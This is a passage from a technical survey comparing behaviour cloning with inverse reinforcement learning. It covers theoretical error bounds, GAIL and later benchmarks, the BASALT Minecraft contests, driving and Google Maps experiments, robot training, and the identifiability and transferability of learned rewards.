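On the ledge, a robot that falls at the first step on 1% of its runs spends 1% of its time in the ravine. A discriminator given complete runs measures a gap of about 0.01, and the robot loses one step per run on average. If the robot fell on every run, the discriminator would measure a gap of about 1. BC's comparison would give a gap of only 0.01 for this robot, because it covers the robot's actions at 100 positions on the ledge, and only one is wrong.

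Practice shows the learner which mistakes do serious damage, but the learner still has to avoid them. To get the gap between complete runs down to 0.01, the robot on the ledge can make the fatal mistake in only one run in a hundred, which is an average error of 0.0001 per position. Swamy and colleagues warn that neither IRL nor DAgger is a "silver bullet" when mistakes are irreversible.

### The cost of practising

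IRL's better bound also assumes that the learner can find a policy that closes the gap, which can be very hard. Suppose each step offers two actions and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. A 20-step task then has 1,048,576 possible runs, and a learner that searches from the first step for a good one may have to try a large share of them. BC makes only 20 separate choices, because the demonstrations show it the right state at every step.

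An IRL algorithm can use the demonstrations in the same way, by starting its practice runs from states that the expert visited. A simulated robot could first practise the last step along the ledge, then the last two, and so on back to the start. This replaces a search over whole runs with a series of small searches, but it requires a simulator or some other way to start the robot in the middle of a task.

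*Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that such shortcuts can't always work, because without further assumptions no efficient IRL algorithm learns a competitive policy in the worst case. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to cases where the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, for instance when a car cannot recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to. If the dynamics are known, a modest number of demonstrations is enough in principle, but the algorithm that achieves this compares every pair of candidate policies, which is impossible for neural networks.

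Their positive result assumes that, for any policy the learner might have and any reward in the class, some policy available to the learner improves on the current one in the expert's states by nearly as much as the best possible actions would. The learner only has to find actions nearly as good as the expert's, even if it can't copy them. The part of the loss caused by imperfect imitation then grows in proportion to T instead of T².

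Starting from the expert's states can still waste effort. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get to that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend also starting from states in other data, such as mediocre runs by the same robot, because the learner can reach them.

### When cloning does not depend on the horizon

For more than a decade, the factor of T² was the standard theoretical objection to BC. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this factor often overstates the problem. They count runs that contain any mistake, rather than mistakes per step.

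Let p be the probability that the copied policy and a deterministic expert disagree at least once during a run. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever of them is in control. The difference between the expert's states and the learner's, which caused the problem in the classical bound, therefore doesn't affect p. If the total reward of a run is always between 0 and G, a run without a disagreement loses nothing and a run with one loses at most G. The expected loss is therefore at most pG, which contains no factor of T. In the ledge example, the policy that fails at the first position has p = 1 because it fails on every run, even though e is only 0.01.

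The number of demonstrations needed to make p small doesn't have to depend on T either. Suppose a learner has 1,024 deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that disagrees with the expert on more than 1% of runs has less than a 0.0044% chance of fitting every one of 1,000 demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore rule out every such candidate with about 96% probability, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

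The log-loss extends the argument to candidates that choose at random. The likelihood of a run is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, so minimising the log-loss fits the distribution of entire runs. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

8G · log( 2|Π| / δ ) / n.

This bound is independent of the horizon under the following conditions:

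- The expert is deterministic, and the expert's policy is among the candidates.
- The learner finds the candidate with the smallest log-loss on the demonstrations.
- The highest possible total reward, G, does not grow with T. This is the case if the reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise.
- The logarithm of the number of candidates does not grow with T. This usually holds if one network with the same parameters chooses the action at every step.

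If every step can earn up to 1, G equals T and the loss grows linearly, as DAgger's does in tasks where the expert can recover. If each step also has a separate policy, the loss grows quadratically again, and DAgger can do better. Learning is slower when the expert is stochastic, because the error shrinks as 1/√n, and with rewards at every step the learner may need on the order of T² demonstrations. If the expert's policy is not among the candidates, some error remains however much data the learner has, and that error may again be multiplied by the horizon.

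Under these conditions, interaction offers no general improvement. Foster and colleagues construct tasks with rewards at every step in which no method can beat the linear rate, even if it can query the expert, knows the dynamics and can recover from any mistake with little loss of reward. They also trained networks to copy other networks of the same design, so a perfect copy was possible. When they lengthened a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and rescaled the rewards to keep the total constant, the learner's shortfall did not grow. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex expert.

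For a long time, IRL had weaker guarantees than these, even though it has access to the environment. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, earlier bounds shrank only as 1/√n and grew quadratically with the horizon. They give a faster rate for rewards with d features, which in favourable cases is also independent of the horizon.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle is a real number, and a copied policy will almost never output exactly the expert's number. The arguments above count any difference as a disagreement, so the policy disagrees with the expert at every step, e and p are both 1, and the bounds give no information. The important quantity is how far the small differences push the car off course. If a deviation grew by 10% at each step, an error of one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

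Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially even when disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. If the learner's policy is also smooth and deterministic, or smooth with the same amount of noise everywhere, its errors on its own runs can be exponentially larger in the horizon T than its errors on the expert's data.

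In the proof, the demonstrations are consistent with two possible pairs of system and expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable, but its policy would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but it would not imitate the expert. A learner that imitates the expert well therefore risks destabilising the system it is actually in.

This theorem applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including IRL without further access to the environment. A learner can't identify which of the two systems it is in by inferring a reward. A learner given the dynamics can identify the system and so avoid the problem, although this may require a great deal of computation.

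Foster and colleagues' bound suits actions chosen from a list, such as tokens or buttons, where a learner can match the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues' result is a worst case for precise continuous control with unknown dynamics. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiment had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain BC works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. If the system is unstable and the data lack this spread, exponential error growth can be unavoidable for any method that does not interact.

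Engineers can also change the form of the policy. Many robots use action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out without a new observation between them. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) analyses systems with smooth, deterministic dynamics, where an ordinary policy's error can grow as 2^T over T steps. Chunks of k actions reduce this growth to (k + 1)^(T/k). Ignoring constants, the factor for a 20-step task is about a million without chunks and 3,125 with chunks of four. A policy that reacts to an earlier state instead of the current one gets the same reduction, so the reduction does not require fewer separate decisions.

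Another common technique divides continuous actions into bins, so that the policy chooses from a list. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that the error from limited data and the error from the width of the bins add up, and that both can grow in proportion to the horizon. More demonstrations reduce only the error from limited data.

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost et al., 2026) describes a policy that keeps the demonstrations after training. At each step, it looks up the most similar recorded states and bases its action on what the expert did there. On simulated control and manipulation tasks, it performed 15–46% better than standard BC with the same data. Some of the fragility that people attribute to copying therefore comes from how a network generalises between examples, and can be reduced without a reward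 or practice.

### Imperfect experts and small networks

Two results from 2026 give further reasons to practise, even when the learner chooses its actions from a list. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who slips at random and a learner that aims to match what the expert would achieve without slips. If the expert slips on 10% of steps, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 is free of slips. The number of demonstrations needed by any method that uses only recordings can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the method is given the expert's slip rate.

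If a learner acts for itself and asks the same unreliable expert for advice, the number of rounds it needs grows only as T². The expert's slips then affect its answers but not the path of the run, so the learner can average them out. This learner doesn't infer a reward either. Sriraman and colleagues offer the result as an explanation for why on-policy training succeeds in language models.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) find a benefit that requires both interaction and something close to a reward. A taxi driver, for example, might choose between two equally fast streets according to complicated personal habits. A small network may be unable to represent those habits, but it could represent the driver's value function, which gives both streets the same score. Their algorithm, OVI, learns the task one step at a time. It runs the policy learned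 so far, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and looks for a next action that scores about as well as the expert's under every candidate value function.

OVI succeeds whenever the true value function is among the candidates, even if no available policy matches the expert's. Viano and colleagues prove that methods that learn only from recordings cannot do this in general, because the amount of data they need depends on the number of states or on the complexity of the expert's policy. In simulated control tasks, OVI beat BC, DAgger and a non-interactive value-based method, by the most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the number of questions to the expert required for the theoretical guarantee can grow as the fifth power of the horizon.

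They also show that having a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one is not enough. Joshi and colleagues' learner needed only a small set of rewards, but it treated each answer as a single action. When a task has several steps and the dynamics are unknown, the learner also has to represent the long-term consequences of actions. These can be complicated even if the reward is simple, as with the row of switches.

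Most of the protection against compounding errors therefore comes from practice. DAgger provides this protection without a reward, while IRL limited to recordings does not provide it in the hard continuous cases. The learned reward helps in a different way, by scoring the learner's attempts when no expert is available to answer questions.

| Learner | Learns a reward or value function? | Acts in the environment? | Theoretical results |
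|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | Loss of up to eT² in general. No dependence on the horizon under Foster and colleagues' conditions. Possible exponential growth with continuous actions. |
| DAgger | No | Yes, and the expert answers questions | Loss of at most uTe, which is linear in T if the expert can recover quickly. No better than cloning on the ledge. |
| IRL from recordings only | Yes | No | The same exponential growth as cloning in the hard continuous cases. A simple value function is not enough to guarantee success. |
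| IRL with practice | Yes | Yes, without further help from the expert | Loss proportional to gT once the learner matches the expert's complete runs. Finding such a policy can take exponentially many attempts. |

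## Experiments in simulated control, games, driving and robotics

Few published comparisons give behaviour cloning and reward learning the same access to the environment. Many also give the methods different data or let engineers add their own knowledge, so a higher score for one method can have several causes.

### Gridworlds

Abbeel and Ng ran an early test in 2004, in grids of 128 by 128 cells. They divided each grid into 64 square blocks and gave a few blocks a positive reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Their IRL method was given the dynamics and the block boundaries, and had to find 64 weights, one per block. One copying method repeated the expert's action in every cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule for each block from the expert's actions there.

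IRL needed far fewer demonstrations than the copying methods to come close to the expert's performance. This is evidence that a simple reward can help, though the environment was built to suit one. The reward was constant within each block, but the best move changed from cell to cell as the agent approached a rewarding block. A policy with one rule per block can't express those changes. The method that copied the expert cell by cell could, but it had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells. However, the experimenters gave IRL exactly the features that defined the true reward, and a complete model of the dynamics, which the copying methods did not use.

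### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why an algorithm whose only purpose is to imitate should learn a reward first. They proved that if nothing restricts the reward, IRL followed by RL returns a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure, meaning how often it visits each combination of state and action. Their method, GAIL, aims for this match directly. It trains a policy and a discriminator network in turn:

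1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the computer records its states and actions.
2. The discriminator learns to output a number D close to 1 for the policy's records and close to 0 for the expert's.
3. An RL algorithm treats log D as a cost and changes the policy slightly to reduce its total cost.
4. The process returns to step 1 with the new policy.

Suppose the learner's car spends 3% of its time close to the kerb and the expert's spends 1%. The best possible value of D there is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, which gives a cost of −0.29. Where the shares are reversed, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. The lower cost draws the learner towards places where the expert spends more time than it does. Once the two match, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action has the same cost. In the ideal case, then, the discriminator ends up with no description of the task. It is a temporary training signal, unlike the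 succinct definition that Ng and Russell had in mind.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with BC on nine control tasks, most of them in the MuJoCo simulator. The experts were policies that they had trained by RL on each task's written reward. These are the average scores with the fewest demonstrations they tried on the MuJoCo tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
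| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Reacher (an arm) | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −32.4 |

The figure for GAIL on Reacher comes from the best of three settings. With 25 demonstrations, behaviour cloning's score rose to 3,384 on Hopper and 3,719 on HalfCheetah, but on Humanoid it reached only 5,661 even with 240 demonstrations.

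### Why the benchmark was hard on cloning

A "demonstration" in this experiment was about 50 state-action pairs, while a full run of the walking tasks can last 1,000 steps. Later researchers also kept only every twentieth pair, to make the tasks harder. Four thinned demonstrations therefore give BC about 200 examples instead of 4,000. Ho and Ermon also set aside 30% of these examples to decide when to stop training. Thinning removes much of the information, though less than 95%, because neighbouring states resemble each other.

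GAIL has the same thinned recordings but can fill the gaps by practice, because the policy has to learn the moves in between to pass through the states that the expert visited. The policy practised for 25 million steps on most of the walking tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is about as much practice as RL needed to train the experts from the true reward. Reacher, where BC did better with four demonstrations, has runs of only 50 steps, so thinning removed little or nothing and mistakes had little time to compound.

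The experiment includes one fairer test of reward simplicity. Ho and Ermon also ran a method that restricts the reward to a weighted sum of given features, as Abbeel and Ng did, and gave it as much practice as GAIL. With four demonstrations, this method matched the expert on Hopper, scoring 3,572, but it scored −2,053 on Ant, far worse than the −70 of random actions. A small class of rewards therefore helped only when it could describe the expert's behaviour. GAIL's discriminator could represent a much wider range of rewards and did about as well or better on nearly every task, so the large gains over BC did not depend on a simple reward.

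### What later tests found

GAIL's scores are ten years old, and its successors need much less interaction with the environment. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices in methods of this kind, using 11 thinned demonstrations per task. RL algorithms that reuse old experience learned from far fewer steps than one that relies on fresh data. Rescaling the network's inputs often changed the score more than the choice of RL algorithm or reward formula did, helping on some tasks and hurting on others. Starting from a cloned policy brought little benefit, because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly degraded it.

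A discriminator with one hidden layer worked best, and the size of the policy network made little difference, but larger value networks did much better. This fits Feng and Zhong's finding that value functions are harder to represent than policies or rewards. It is weaker evidence about rewards, since a discriminator only has to detect how the current policy differs from the expert.

Orsini and colleagues also found that the formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward can produce behaviour by itself. GAIL's formula always gives a positive reward. If the discriminator can't tell the learner from the expert, the reward is about 0.69 per step, so a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps gets 693 points and one that falls after 100 gets 69. In Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, a run ends when the robot falls, so the formula rewards staying upright, whatever the expert did. It did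 much better than other formulas on tasks like these, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers added an artificial state to represent the time after a run has ended. They concluded that this bias had driven the learning more than imitation had. The bias probably contributed to GAIL's original scores too, although it can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where runs have a fixed length.

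Several of the conclusions changed with human demonstrations, which were available for two tasks in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers a nail. The best discriminators for these demonstrations were smaller and needed more regularisation (techniques that stop a network from memorising its data). They also did better when they compared only the states and ignored the person's actions, whereas including actions helped with most machine-made demonstrations.

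Orsini and colleagues suspect that this result comes from differences in timing. People pause to think, and they chose when to end a demonstration, while the simulated agent always had exactly 200 steps. To match the person's states, the agent may have had to make the same movement at a different speed. The result could also support learning "what" instead of "how", since a method that sees only states can copy outcomes without copying the exact movements. With only two tasks it's hard to tell, but the result is a good reason to distrust rankings of imitation methods based on machine-generated demonstrations. The study compared versions of adversarial imitation with each other, so it doesn't show how well BC would have done on the same human data.

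### Minecraft tasks without a written reward

In the benchmarks described so far, researchers had a written reward, hid it from the learner and used it to score the result. The BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 had no written reward. Teams built agents for four tasks in Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up animals beside a village, and build a house in the village's style. Rohin Shah, one of the organisers, said on the podcast TalkRL that a waterfall is hard to detect with hand-written code.

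The organisers supplied human demonstrations and a BC baseline, and allowed any method. People then watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better. The organisers converted these choices into scores, which can be compared only within the same year.

| Year | Entry | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS | Hand-written rules, image classifier, cloned navigation | 0.67 |
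| 2021 | Obsidian | IRL that learns a Q-function | 0.61 |
| 2021 | NotYourRL | Q-function trained by imitation | 0.55 |
| 2021 | Baseline | BC | −0.21 |
| 2022 | GoUp | Hand-written rules, object detectors, cloned movement | 0.73 |
| 2022 | UniTeam | Copying from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| 2022 | voggite | BC with more weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| 2022 | Baseline | BC | −0.32 |
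| 2022 | KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward learned from comparisons | −0.36 |
| 2022 | KABasalt | Reward learned from comparisons | −0.38 |

The competition's organisers warn in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) that the top three might have finished in a different order if the entries had been judged again. KAIROS labelled about 82,000 images to train a classifier that recognises caves, animals and other objects. A hand-written program used the classifier's output to decide what the agent should do next, and a cloned policy handled navigation. Obsidian scored almost as well using much less knowledge of the game. It used IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function from demonstrations and practice, and a Q-function implies both a policy and a reward. Obsidian's result is the best evidence for IRL in either contest,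 but its agent practised during training, so the learned reward may not explain its success.

NotYourRL also trained a reward model but left it out of the final entry. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. The team had run out of time to collect human judgements, so they used a program that ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above a random policy's, and later clips above earlier ones. A network can score well on such pairs by recognising human play, without learning what makes a good waterfall.

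Teams in the 2022 contest started from a stronger cloned policy, OpenAI's VPT, which was pre-trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. They also received more than 600 hours of demonstrations. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. UniTeam's agent looked up the most similar moment in the recordings and repeated the person's next actions until the two situations diverged, or for at most 128 steps. Like the similar retrieval method of Pfeifer and colleagues, it beat ordinary BC without using a reward.

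The two prize-winning teams that learned rewards from comparisons finished slightly below the BC baseline. This is weak evidence against their approach, because the rules limited training to four days on one older graphics card and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks, and KABasalt had to spend much of its effort getting its software components to work together. The judges also rated many pairs of agents equally good. All the agents scored far below two expert players, who received 2.17 and 2.43.

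GoUp's lead came mainly from the waterfall and house tasks. For the house, the team wrote fixed sequences of actions that built pillars, walls and doors. The organisers had chosen these tasks because rewards for them are hard to write, yet a team could still write much of the policy by hand. In Minecraft at that time, engineering mattered more than the choice between cloning and reward learning.

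### Driving with recorded traffic

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving company Waymo found that standard BC could not handle complex driving situations even with 30 million examples. They altered the recorded trajectories to include collisions and driving off the road, and added penalties for such events to the training loss. The resulting network drove a real car. The altered trajectories supplied missing data and the penalties specified by hand what to avoid, but the method did not infer a reward.

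Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, later came close to the comparison that most experiments lack. They used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, and tested four methods in a simulator:

- BC copied the recordings without practice.
- MGAIL, a relative of GAIL, practised with a discriminator as its source of reward.
- SAC, an RL algorithm, practised with a written reward and no demonstrations.
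- BC-SAC practised with the written reward while also copying the recordings.

The written reward has two parts. One deducts points once the gap to another vehicle falls below a metre, and the other once the car comes within a metre of the road's edge. BC-SAC maximises

expected return + λ × average log π(a | s) on the human data,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy. In unfamiliar ones, where the recordings are of little help, the penalties matter more.

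A separate model rated how likely each scene was to end in a collision or near miss. The following results are for policies trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
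| SAC | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

MGAIL's advantage over BC suggests that practice can help even when nobody writes a reward, although the two methods also differ in other ways. BC-SAC did better still in the hardest scenes, probably because of its written penalties. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL treats a slight scrape as almost normal driving because it has no explicit penalty for touching another object. Over all scenes, however, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC.

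The last column points to a flaw in the reward, which doesn't include progress. A car parked in a clear spot therefore receives zero, the highest possible score. SAC alone drove 71% of the distance, with abrupt acceleration and swerving. Copying made BC-SAC more inclined to move and gave it a more natural driving style, but it still drove less far than the human driver, which may account for some of its safety. In a separate test, a small bonus for progress restored much of the distance with little loss of safety.

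Data selection mattered at least as much as the algorithm. When trained on all scenes, BC failed in 9.7% of the hardest ones. Training on only the most difficult tenth reduced this to 5.8%, a bigger drop than switching from BC to BC-SAC produced. The simulator replayed the recorded movements of other road users, so they could not react. Of 40 sampled BC-SAC failures, 15 happened because its car had departed from the recording and another car drove into it.

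The experiment supports combining a simple written reward with imitation. A few lines can state that a car should not hit things or leave the road, while the conventions of ordinary driving are easier to copy than to write down. The experiment doesn't test whether a reward is easier to infer than a policy. Later research has also added learned rewards to cloned driving policies. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, cites Gen-Drive, a 2024 system that combines a generative driving policy with reward modelling and RL, and a 2025 project that fine-tunes a trajectory model with RLHF.

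### Routes in Google Maps

Route planning is the clearest case of a large company having a practical reason to learn a reward. The 360-million-parameter reward that Rawat and Rust mention comes from Barnes and colleagues' *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). They modelled the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states, where each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. They then used IRL to estimate how much travellers like or dislike each stretch.

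A reward is attractive here because the destination changes, as the dock's location did in the warehouse. It also reduces the computation needed to run the service. Google can compute the rewards once and store them, then use a fast search program to find the best route for each request. A cloned policy would have to run at every junction of every requested route.

A suggested route counted as a success only if it matched the traveller's actual route exactly. For driving worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of trips, and a version with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads matched 42.8%. Routes chosen using the learned reward matched 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16% over the hand-tuned version.

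Tests in nine metropolitan areas show where the gain came from:

| Reward for driving | Parameters in the global version | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned penalties | Not stated | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate value for each stretch of road | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate values | About 360 million | 50.3% |

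A short list of weights achieved a little over a third of the total improvement. Most of the rest required a value for each road. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less, since the best beat the next best by only 0.2 percentage points with the same reward model.

Some of those individual values don't reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive value for the gated stretch, which cancelled the mistake and improved the routes. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn more generally that a flexible reward can absorb observation errors and unavailable options, and that a model can match people's routes without recovering what they want. They review work up to August 2026 and find strong evidence for planning across large networks, but still limited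 evidence for real interventions and for transfer between networks.

Barnes and colleagues show that a reward is practical when the dynamics are known, a fast planner already exists and the goal changes with every request. Even then, training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years, spread across many machines. They did not test BC, so their results don't show that a reward beats a cloned network that receives the destination as an input.

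### Robots that start as clones

On physical robots, any of these conditions may fail. Cloth and stuck doors are hard to simulate, and practice on a real robot takes time and breaks things. Developers of general-purpose robot models have therefore relied heavily on behaviour cloning and introduced rewards afterwards.

One way to use a reward is to choose among the actions a cloned policy proposes, without changing the policy. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, study objects whose behaviour a camera cannot reveal, such as a closed door that might open by pushing or by pulling. A network trained on good actions proposes several movements. A second network, the verifier, scores them based on what the robot has already tried, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. If a push has just failed, the verifier only has to give another push a low score.

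Suppose the first network proposes a good action 90% of the time, the verifier judges any action correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Having the verifier choose between two proposals then raises the success rate from 90% to 97%. The verifier helps on average as long as it is right more than half the time.

In simulated tests with cupboards, drawers and similar objects, the robot had 30 steps to open each one at least 90% of the way. A single network that mapped the history of attempts directly to an action failed on 20% of objects. The proposals and verifier together failed on 2%. An earlier system with a hand-written consistency check failed on 6%.

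Of the robot results here, this one bears most directly on whether judging an action is easier than producing it, but the training data were not equal. Li and colleagues trained the verifier on good and random actions with a score for each, so it learned explicitly from failures, whereas imitation trains a network mainly on good actions. They took the correct actions and the scores from the simulator, which has information about how each door opens. A fairer test of simplicity would also train the action-producing network on the same scored failures.

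Developers can also use rewards to retrain the cloned policy itself. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, trained its π0 model of 2024 mainly by imitation, on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. In November 2025, it introduced a method called RECAP that improves a later model, π0.6, with experience:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a human operator sometimes takes over to correct it.
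2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A value network learns to predict how close the robot is to finishing successfully.
4. Each recorded action gets a label that says whether it led to a better outcome than the value network expected.
5. The policy trains on all the data by supervised learning, with this label as an extra input. In use, the robot asks the policy for an action with the "better" label.

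The company reported that, on some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

The reward in RECAP specifies only that the robot should finish successfully and not take too long. But people supplied this reward directly, and the robot did not infer it from demonstrations. A success label also gives little information about how to fold a shirt, so the method depends on a cloned policy that already succeeds some of the time. The operators' corrections are the kind of data that DAgger collects, and the final step is still a form of imitation, in which the policy learns from its own better actions as well as from people's.

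## Does a learned reward carry over to new circumstances?

Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is "transferable" is about new environments, but in most of the experiments with simulators and robots, the learner worked in the same environment as the expert. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines transferability formally. A learned reward transfers to a new environment if the optimal policy for that reward is also nearly optimal for the expert's true reward in that environment.

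A reward can fit the demonstrations but fail to carry over to new circumstances. The zero reward, for example, fits any demonstrations because it makes every policy optimal, but it gives a robot no guidance in a new building. The soft-optimal model excludes the zero reward in most cases, because it predicts that a robot with that reward would choose at random, and experts usually don't. But another ambiguity remains even under that model.

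### Two rewards and a locked door

Suppose a robot starts in a hall and has to reach a charging dock. A door leads straight from the hall to the dock. The robot can also go through a side room, which takes two moves. The worker who demonstrates the task dislikes every move equally, so the true reward is −1 per move. Compare it with a second reward:

| Move | True reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
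| Hall: through the door to the dock | −1 | 2 |
| Hall: into the side room | −1 | 1 |
| Side room: on to the dock | −1 | 0 |

The second reward comes from potential-based shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Give each state a number Φ, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

new reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is 1 and the potentials are −3 for the hall, −1 for the side room and 0 for the dock. Over a whole run, the potentials in between cancel, so both routes gain 3 points and their returns rise from −1 and −2 to 2 and 1. With β = 1, the soft-optimal robot uses the door on 73% of runs under either reward, so nobody could tell the two rewards apart from any number of demonstrations in this building. Engineers sometimes add such terms because points for progress can speed up learning.

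Now suppose someone locks the door, so that pushing it leaves the robot in the hall. Under the true reward, the robot loses a point with each push, so it should go round. Under the second reward, the table still gives 2 points for choosing the door. If the robot has ten moves, it earns 20 points by pushing ten times and 1 by going round immediately.

The failure comes from storing the reward by state and action. The shaping formula uses the state the robot actually reaches, so a program that recalculated it would give a failed push −1. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping in this form leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, and that it is the only transformation sure to do so when the dynamics are unknown. But the worker's logs contain no failed pushes, so a learner has no data on what reward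 a failed push should get.

The same problem arises when a cloned policy's log-probabilities are used as a reward. If the worker uses the door on 99% of runs, the reward is −0.01 for the door and −4.6 for the side room. Pushing against the locked door ten times then gives a total of −0.1, which is still much higher than the reward for going round.

### What the expert's behaviour can reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy. Choose any number V(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces both the observed policy and those values:

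r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · (expected V of the next state).

Setting V to zero gives the log-probability reward, and other choices give the true reward and its shaped versions. On the warehouse floor with 1,024 cells and four directions, a reward consists of 4,096 numbers. The policy has only three independent probabilities per cell, or 3,072 in total, so 1,024 degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives.

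Demonstrations in a second environment can rule out rewards that fit the first. If the worker goes round after somebody locks the door, the reward table with 2 points for pushing no longer fits. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two experts with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors determine that reward up to an added constant, if the experts' situations differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this condition fails, leaving the reward ambiguous, if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second would turn it into the same new reward.

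Experts with different discount factors help identify the reward because they weigh the future differently while sharing the same immediate reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts in one environment who differ only in their discount factor. Comparing a patient and an impatient driver on the same roads, for example, could show whether people take a street because they like it or because of where it leads.

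The leftover constant is harmless in a process that never ends, since every policy collects it at every step. It matters if a run can end early, because policies can then collect it a different number of times. In the three-by-three maze, adding 2 to the reward for each move would turn −1 into 1, and the robot would take the longer, five-move route. GAIL's formula had a similar bias, which favoured robots that stayed upright.

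*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) separates what a person always cares about, such as courtesy on the road, from the goal of a particular task, such as parking. It shows that a learner who can choose the tasks can find the lasting preferences by binary search. In the paper's construction, a person in any room can stay or leave for a reference room worth zero, and the learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.5 but leaves at 0.75, the room is worth between 0.5 and 0.75 to them. Seven rounds are enough to find every room's value, between −1 and 1, to within 0.01, however many rooms there are. However, each round must reveal the person's optimal choice in every room, which is more than a single recorded run shows.

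A learner that can't choose its tasks may never identify the reward. Even so, Amin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of tasks in which it does worse than the person by more than ε. The bound grows as d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown values.

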